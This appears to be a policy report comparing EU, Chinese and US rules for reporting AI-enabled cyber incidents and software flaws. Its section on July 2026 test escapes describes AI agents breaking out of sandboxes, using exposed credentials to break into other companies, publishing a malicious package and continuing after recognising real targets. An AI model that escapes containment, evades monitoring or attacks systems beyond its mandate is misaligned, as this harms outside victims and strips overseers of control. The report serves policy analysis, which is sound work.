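| 4 March | Software maker | Early warning of the exploited flaw | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 6 March | Software maker | Fuller notification | Cyber Resilience Act |
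| 15 March | Kestrel's developer | First report of the breach | AI Act, through the code |
| 24 March | Software maker | Final report on the flaw | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 4 April | Water company | Final report | NIS2 |
| 29 June | Kestrel's developer | Final report | AI Act, through the code |

Each report contains information that the others lack. The water company knows what the attack damaged, the software maker knows how the flaw works, and only Kestrel's developer can see what the attackers asked the model to do. The water company may never find out that the attackers used AI. It reports to Portuguese authorities, while the developer reports to the AI Office, so somebody has to notice that the reports concern the same attack. Until then, the national authority cannot warn other operators that Kestrel's safeguards have failed.

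The EU has merged some of these channels. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers file reports through a single platform that reaches both a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the amended AI Act, companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model report its serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to national authorities.

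In November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader merger, with ENISA running a single entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The changes to NIS2 and the GDPR are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the proposal, the water company would file once on 4 March instead of twice. The proposal appears to leave out reports under the AI code, so it would not by itself connect the developer's information with the victim's.

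A single portal would also give attackers one place to look for details of unrepaired flaws and breached networks. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting systems themselves. It might be safer to give each incident a shared reference number and let the authorities exchange only the details they need.

A common form would still have to record which tools an AI agent used, what it stored in its memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. Investigators need these details because an attack by an agent can involve dozens of steps. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not list these details, and the minimum storage period is six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory could remain undetected for longer than that, and the operator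 may have deleted the evidence by then.

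## China's rules on AI security, flaws and incidents

Chinese authorities receive reports sooner than their European counterparts, and about more kinds of flaw. A critical infrastructure operator has one hour to report a serious incident, and a software maker has two days to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in its product, even if nobody has exploited it. The rules for AI models contain far fewer requirements about hacking. Companies have to test many public AI services before launch, but the tests mainly check whether a model produces forbidden or discriminatory content.

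### AI in the Cybersecurity Law

China amended its main cybersecurity law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments added the law's first article on AI (Caixin, *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause*, 2025). Under Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The article also encourages the use of AI in cyber defence. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, highlights this among other changes.

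All of these clauses describe what the state will do. Article 20 does not require a developer to measure its model's hacking ability, protect the model's parameters or report a dangerous result. It gives regulators a basis for writing such rules later.

Other parts of the amendment, which have more immediate force, raise fines and extend the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), for failures with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The law now also covers foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity more generally. That could in principle include a foreign developer whose AI agent broke into a Chinese network.

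### What companies test before launch

China's closest equivalent to a pre-release evaluation comes from rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service is open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has registered hundreds of services.

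A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

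None of these tests measures offensive cyber capability, so a model could pass them all and still be able to take over a company's network. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to the danger that people could use AI to write malware, but it includes no test or pass mark for this.

The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a security company that keeps a flaw-finding model for its own staff may never have to register it.

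Some Chinese researchers do measure AI models' hacking ability. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models from several countries and judged that none had reached its warning level for cyberattacks. That result is now badly out of date, and developers do not have to follow the laboratory's thresholds. Chinese security agencies may run secret tests, as the NSA does, but there is little public evidence either way.

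### The safety framework and open-weight models

The standards committee and China's national cyber emergency response team published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. This voluntary guidance deals with hacking more directly than the registration tests do. The framework lists automated cyberattacks among the ways people could misuse AI. It also warns that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to build malicious versions, and that a defect in a base model can spread to every product built on it.

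The framework suggests grading risks by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. This is a sensible way to decide which systems need attention, but it does not set a level of hacking ability at which a developer should withhold a model's weights, so each developer would have to choose that level itself.

Binding rules may follow. The State Council, China's cabinet, put new AI legislation and a cybercrime law on its 2026 agenda, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki. But an agenda item is weak evidence of what a law will contain, and the government has strong reasons not to restrict open-weight models, which have won Chinese companies users around the world.

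### One hour to report an incident

China's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to all network operators in the country, whether Chinese or foreign. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that earlier laws already contained the main reporting duties. The measures set out the procedure, including how to grade an incident and whom to tell.

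Incidents are sorted into four grades, and reporting is compulsory from the second lowest, "relatively large", upwards. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak affecting more than a million people as an example of that grade. An incident needs to meet only one of the criteria for a grade. The table shows two of the criteria, and others cover interrupted services and the number of residents affected.

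| Grade | People whose data leaked | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Relatively large | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan |
| General (no compulsory report under the measures) | Fewer | Less |

Critical infrastructure operators have one hour to report a cybersecurity incident and most other operators have four, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. The law firm thinks the period probably starts when the operator learns of the incident, although the measures do not specify this.

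Suppose a Chinese power company that runs critical infrastructure discovers at 09:00 on 2 March that attackers have copied the records of 12 million customers. The leak counts as major, so the company must tell the police and the government department responsible for protecting its sector by 10:00. If that department receives the report at 10:00, it has until 10:30 to inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. The company can report the basic facts first and add the cause later. If it finishes dealing with the incident on 20 March, a final report is due within 30 days, by 19 April.

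An ordinary retailer with the same leak would have until 13:00 to tell its provincial cyberspace office, which would then have an hour to inform the CAC.

The EU would give the power company 24 hours for its first warning. China's one-hour deadline has an advantage against automated attacks, because officials might be able to warn other power companies while the attackers are still at work. But few companies understand a break-in after an hour, and the engineers who could explain it are also trying to stop it. The company also grades the severity of its own incident, so it may be tempted to choose "general" and report nothing. To discourage this, the measures set heavier penalties for concealment and allow leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. There is little public evidence on whether this works.

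The grades depend mostly on harm that has already happened. An intruder who has entered the power company's systems but has not yet stolen or damaged anything might not trigger a report, unless officials treated the break-in as a serious threat to national security or public order. The EU's rules cover such cases more clearly. China's grades also do not depend on whether the attacker used AI, so the reports will not necessarily help officials count AI attacks.

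### Two days to report a flaw

A separate rule, in force since September 2021, covers flaws that attackers may not know about. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) gives the rule's purpose as getting vulnerabilities patched promptly and helping users protect themselves. A company that finds or hears of a flaw in its own product must verify it and arrange a repair. It must also report the flaw's affected versions, technical characteristics and likely harm to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.

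Under the rule, anyone who finds a flaw generally has to wait until a fix is available before publishing details, and needs government approval to publish during an important event, according to the law firm Garrigues. Finders may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A maker that fails to repair or report a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

The rule requires vendors to report flaws, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says, and only encourages independent researchers to tell the ministry. Other accounts differ on who has to report. Insurance Journal (2026) refers to legal requirements that force researchers to disclose flaws, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* applies the two-day deadline to network operators.

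Researchers may feel more pressure than the text of the rules suggests. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so the duty on makers did not obviously apply.

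### Faster repair or a supply of weapons?

Two days is usually too little time to write and distribute a patch, so the ministry will often learn how to attack a product while its users are still exposed. Critics fear that the ministry passes this information to state hackers.

The best evidence on where China's flaw reports go comes from *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study traced China's flaw databases and found that the industry ministry shares reports with the national emergency response team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Spies could therefore see the flaws before a patch exists, but the study does not establish that they have used a particular report in an attack.

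Evidence from attacks is weaker. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the rule's first full year. But Google's later counts of zero-days used by Chinese state-backed spies show no steady rise, with seven in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and traced to China, and the groups could have found the flaws themselves, so the counts don't show whether the rule has helped Chinese hackers.

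The official purpose is plausible too. A ministry that knows about a flaw can press a slow company to fix it and warn operators that use the product. The limits on publication also keep details from criminals until users have a fix. But the main support for this view is the text of the rule, and there is little public evidence on whether Chinese companies patch faster than they did before 2021.

Both purposes could be genuine, because using a report for intelligence does not stop the company that filed it from fixing the flaw. Other governments also keep some flaws secret for spying, including the United States, which has a formal process for deciding which to disclose. China differs mainly in forcing companies to report flaws to the government. The EU also requires manufacturers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule would pose much less risk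 if officials received technical details only after a patch was ready, though they would then be less able to warn operators early.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

AI could greatly increase the number of unpatched flaws on the ministry's list. Suppose a Chinese software company uses a model that finds 500 real flaws a month, and each takes 14 days to repair, about the average that Anthropic reported for serious open-source flaws. If the company reports every flaw on the second day, officials know about it for 12 days before the patch. At any time, the ministry would hold details of about 200 unpatched flaws from this one company (500 ÷ 30 × 12). If the company could not keep up with repairs, the number would keep growing.

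Each flaw would also become easier to use. An intelligence agency that once had to pick out the most promising reports could have a model work through the whole list, and so could any foreign spy or criminal who stole the list.

The larger list would help defenders somewhat, because with thousands of reports the ministry might notice that many products share the same faulty component and have it repaired once. But officials would need enough staff to sort the reports, and AI tools also report flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. The rule was written for human researchers and doesn't specify whether the two-day deadline starts when an AI model first flags a possible flaw or when a person confirms it. If the ministry chose the earlier date, companies would have to send it many false alarms.

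The Chinese security company 360 may already be testing the system. By April it had reported finding close to 1,000 flaws with AI, some of them at a Chinese hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. By June its count had reached 3,432, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3% (TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*). The rest may be false, trivial or not yet checked, so the larger figure is not good evidence of what the tool can do.

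### China's response to Mythos Preview

Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, and no Chinese company was among Project Glasswing's launch partners. The best-documented Chinese reactions to Mythos Preview came from companies and commentators, and there is little public evidence of what regulators did in response.

Few observers openly doubted Anthropic's figures, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions. One security researcher thought it reasonable to give large companies a head start, because the model would let people with little skill carry out attacks. A business publication more cynically compared restricted access to selling protection.

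Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones, but their suppliers could not use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC therefore expected Chinese infrastructure to remain exposed for longer. They were partly right, because although Chinese users can install a public Linux patch on the day it appears, they get no early warning and no help with software that only Chinese organisations use.

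360 responded by building its own tools, and in June it presented one for finding flaws and another for automating defence. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, argued that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", Quartz (2026) reported. He also admitted that his company's technology was 20 to 30% less capable, according to TechRadar. Red Hot Cyber reports that 360 has formed a coalition of Chinese firms similar to Project Glasswing, and that it is under US sanctions over suspected supplies to the Chinese military. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, told Bloomberg that the underlying abilities were maturing even if 360 had overstated some of its results.

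Moonshot AI planned to publish the parameters of Kimi K3 despite the model's hacking ability, which was nearly the opposite of Anthropic's approach. Publication would give Chinese defenders a capable model that no American company or official could take away, but it would also give that model to attackers everywhere.

### Talks with the United States

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Before the first round in September, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

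US and Chinese negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi approved a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

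As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, Xi called for coordination on AI security, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

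An alert channel would be most useful for accidents. If an American company's test agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might mistake the attack for a military operation, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The channel would do little about attacks that either government had ordered, since neither would announce its own spying.

Sharing technical details will be harder. A useful warning might have to describe an unpatched flaw, and American officials would be reluctant to send that to a government they suspect of collecting flaws for its hackers. Chinese officials could have the same concern about the NSA. Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say little. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

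## The July 2026 test escapes and who had to be told

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other companies' systems. Both developers informed victims and the public, but no American law clearly required them to tell the government. A US–Chinese alert channel would be most useful for this kind of accident.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

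Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it disclosed a break-in "different from anything we had handled before", according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026).

The intruders were OpenAI's test agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. On 8 July, agents got out through a flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and got in with the help of login details left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, and they copied four private code repositories. The research model did most of this.

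OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by test agents, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package software. They shut it down and blocked the known routes, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its investigation also found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

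A new alert on 19 July led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their findings the next day. OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not disclosed the break-in.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

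### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

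In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. It identified the company as real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it had stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

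| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the intrusions happened | 8–13 July | April at the earliest |
| Earlier warnings | May to early July | None that staff noticed |
| When the developer identified them | 20 July | 24 July |
| When it told the victims | 20 July | 27 July, for two of the three |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The distinction matters for preventing the next incident, but it made little difference to the victims. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Without the review they might never have known, since even a strict reporting law cannot take effect until somebody detects the incident.

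OpenAI later found that its agents had affected more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). AISI and Meta also reported incidents during tests. By 18 November, California's governor was citing "dozens" of recent escapes in which models exploited flaws on outside platforms, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). These cases were mostly disclosed voluntarily, so the true number could be higher.

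### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the only major American reporting law for AI developers in force in July. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

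A covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

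A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Nobody reported injuries from the July break-ins, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth comes closer to applying, because OpenAI's agents evaded the company's network controls and passed messages through a channel it had not intended. OpenAI had also designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for tests may not apply. But a regulator would have to decide whether evading a technical barrier counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe.

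The state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents did (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The state's reading seems more natural, but it defeats part of the law's purpose. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Agents that can break into a well-known technology company have such capabilities, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

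A broader definition would not have produced a much faster warning. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, in which case they must tell law enforcement. The final law counts the 15 days from discovery, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August and Anthropic until 8 August, well after both had gone public. The reports would, however, have provided a confidential account with details that the companies kept out of their public posts. According to the California Legislature, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

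Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law doesn't fine them for failing to. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

### New York's RAISE Act

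New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. It also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and is aimed at developers with revenue above $500 million. It has a much shorter reporting deadline, giving developers 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred to tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

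Even if RAISE had been in force, OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have had to report the July events. Any required reports would have been due by 23 July for OpenAI and 27 July for Anthropic. The version of RAISE that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have fitted the events much better, because it covered some failures of control and autonomous behaviour that only demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the definitions close to California's.

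Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer operating nationwide may therefore have to report one incident to several states while the federal government receives no report, unless Congress passes one of the bills now before it.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December that would lower California's threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the July events. The bill's more useful change would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

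### The federal law for victims

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) puts the duty to report an attack on the organisation that suffers it. Congress passed the act in 2022, but the duty takes effect only through a final rule from CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. It then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

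The law would give a covered organisation 72 hours to report an incident from when it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposed rule would cover about 300,000 organisations, mostly larger companies in critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology. If a company failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court. Many commenters asked the agency to narrow the rule, so the final rule may cover fewer organisations.

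Hugging Face might have qualified as a technology company. It knew of the break-in by 16 July, so its report would have been due by 19 July, a day before OpenAI worked out what had happened. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces of the attack. If they had found it in time to include it in the report, CISA could have alerted OpenAI while the test agents were still running. A victim's report would have been more useful for alerting OpenAI than anything the state laws require.

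CIRCIA would have helped less with Anthropic's victims, because an organisation cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The two that Anthropic contacted on 27 July would have had until about 30 July to report, if the law covered them. OpenAI's agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's network, so the company might have had to report as a victim. It could have argued that the activity came from its own authorised test, although it had never authorised the agents to attack that network.

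| Law | In force in July 2026? | Who reports | Would the July events have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | The developer, to California's emergency office | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | No | The developer, to New York's financial regulator | Probably not |
| CIRCIA | No | The victim, to CISA | Possibly, if the final rule covers the victim |

Even with CIRCIA in force, CISA might not learn which attacks involved AI agents. It updated its reporting form in November to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, but Mascellino mentions no new question about AI agents.

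### A threshold that frontier models may not reach

Both state laws assume that the most capable models need more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that had pushed the frontier forward.

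Whether the laws cover a model depends partly on which operations they count. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. New York's amended law counts operations in much the same way. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate, just below the threshold. Adding 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the laws would cover the model.

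Anthropic's low figures cannot easily be explained by the omission of later training stages. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a follow-up statement on Twitter confirmed that the figures include training after the initial run. It is less clear whether they include the computing used to produce artificial training data. SB 53 does not specifically address this, so two developers could report different totals for similar models.

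Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, since a single model above the threshold is enough. But the reporting duty covers incidents involving frontier models, so an incident involving a smaller model might not be reportable even if somebody died. Kaplan did not name the models below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were among them and that Mythos and Fable might be above it. If he is right about Opus, the model responsible for Anthropic's most serious break-in was outside SB 53 altogether. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably still cover many such models.

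California lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would be the simplest fix, but it might need lowering again as training becomes more efficient.

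Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses as a possible basis for limits on AI development, would not be a good replacement. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and much of a model's coding skill comes from that later stage. For incident reports, legislators could drop the technical threshold and require any developer above a certain revenue to report when one of its models enters an outside system without permission. The rule should also cover smaller companies whose models do well on hacking tests.

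### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The federal government can also learn about an incident afterwards by demanding documents. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed issuing subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios.

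The FTC can act against unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. It could argue that a company deceived customers by advertising strong safety controls it knew were failing, or treated outsiders unfairly by exposing them to harm they could not avoid. Either argument might be difficult because Hugging Face was not harmed by a product it had bought. The agency also cannot investigate an incident until it knows about it. Its subpoenas may produce a fuller account of the July events than any reporting law would have, but too late for anyone to warn the next victim. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

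### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found several faults in its test environments that models had exploited, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI's discoveries in May, June and early July were also near misses, at least for Hugging Face.

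The July events provide some evidence that sharing such information works. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and identified all three incidents by the following day, although the earliest dated from April. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, Anthropic might have found its open internet connection before Mythos 5 used it. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already has an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. If anyone sent a warning about the escapes through the Forum before 21 July, it did not prompt Anthropic's review.

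California's governor has proposed expanded incident reporting and verified containment measures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A fairly narrow near-miss rule might, for example, require developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model reached a network it was supposed to be blocked from, or obtained a password nobody had given it. A broader rule could overwhelm officials with reports of trivial faults.

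Fear of liability is the main objection to disclosure. A written report of a near miss could later help a victim prove that the developer knew about the danger. Lawyers for Hugging Face, for example, would want to know about OpenAI's decision to continue testing after the 27 June alert. Regulators may also open an investigation after a disclosure, as the FTC and perhaps the European Commission have done. Anthropic's case shows the incentive to stay silent most clearly, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing and it might have been better off not telling them.

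Aviation faced a similar problem. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided hitting a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA jet hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but many pilots did not trust the agency because it could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the report involves an accident or a crime.

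Under similar terms, OpenAI could have filed a protected report after finding the compromised software on 5 July, and other developers could have checked their own systems that week. The later break-in at Hugging Face would have counted as an accident, so the victim could still have sued and regulators could still have acted. Legislators could also protect only the report itself and let victims prove their case with other evidence. CIRCIA already does this by keeping reports out of court and barring regulators from basing an enforcement action solely on them.

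Anonymity would be harder to arrange than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so competitors could often guess which one had filed a report. It therefore matters more who receives the reports. CAISI has the technical staff to understand them, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Developers might be as wary of CAISI as pilots were of the FAA. They would probably report more to a body with no power over releases.

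## Gold Eagle and help for hospitals, small banks and utilities

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies to help small operators obtain security tools and to set up a national clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026. It can sort reports and coordinate repairs, but operators still have to install the patches, and a warning is of little use to a hospital whose only technician has no time to do that. Federal help for the smallest operators had been shrinking for over a year when Gold Eagle opened.

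### Why finding flaws faster does not fix them

Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July 2026 release, according to The CyberWire. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* reports that submissions to its flaw-reporting platform rose 92% in a year, while repairs lagged far behind. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells help with it, but the open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down also complained of a backlog.

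Suppose a rural hospital's technician has ten hours a week for patches, and each patch takes two hours to test and install, so the technician can handle five a week. If eight relevant patches arrive each week, the backlog grows by about 156 in a year. If AI tools double the number of patches, it grows by about 570. Good advice on which patches to install first would make the hospital safer, but it wouldn't let the technician install more than five a week.

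Some equipment is much harder to patch than an office computer. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that patching such devices isn't as easy as running a software update. Even when the manufacturer of a hospital scanner supplies a patch, the hospital has to reschedule patients while the machine is off. A water plant may depend on a controller whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago. The plant can cut the controller off from the internet instead, but that also takes skilled work.

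Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. In March, the security firm Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Even a hospital that installed every patch immediately would have been exposed to such flaws for a week on average.

Larger organisations also struggle to repair flaws on time, and a clinic with no security staff is unlikely to do better. CISA keeps a catalogue of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, with repair deadlines for federal agencies. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says agencies are missing those deadlines.

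Microsoft estimated in 2025 that an average rural hospital would need roughly $30,000 to $40,000 for basic protections. For about 2,000 rural hospitals, that comes to between $60 million and $80 million, which is modest by the standards of the AI industry. Water supply is more fragmented, with about 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Most serve fewer than 3,300 people, and many have no computer specialist.

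### What section 2 orders

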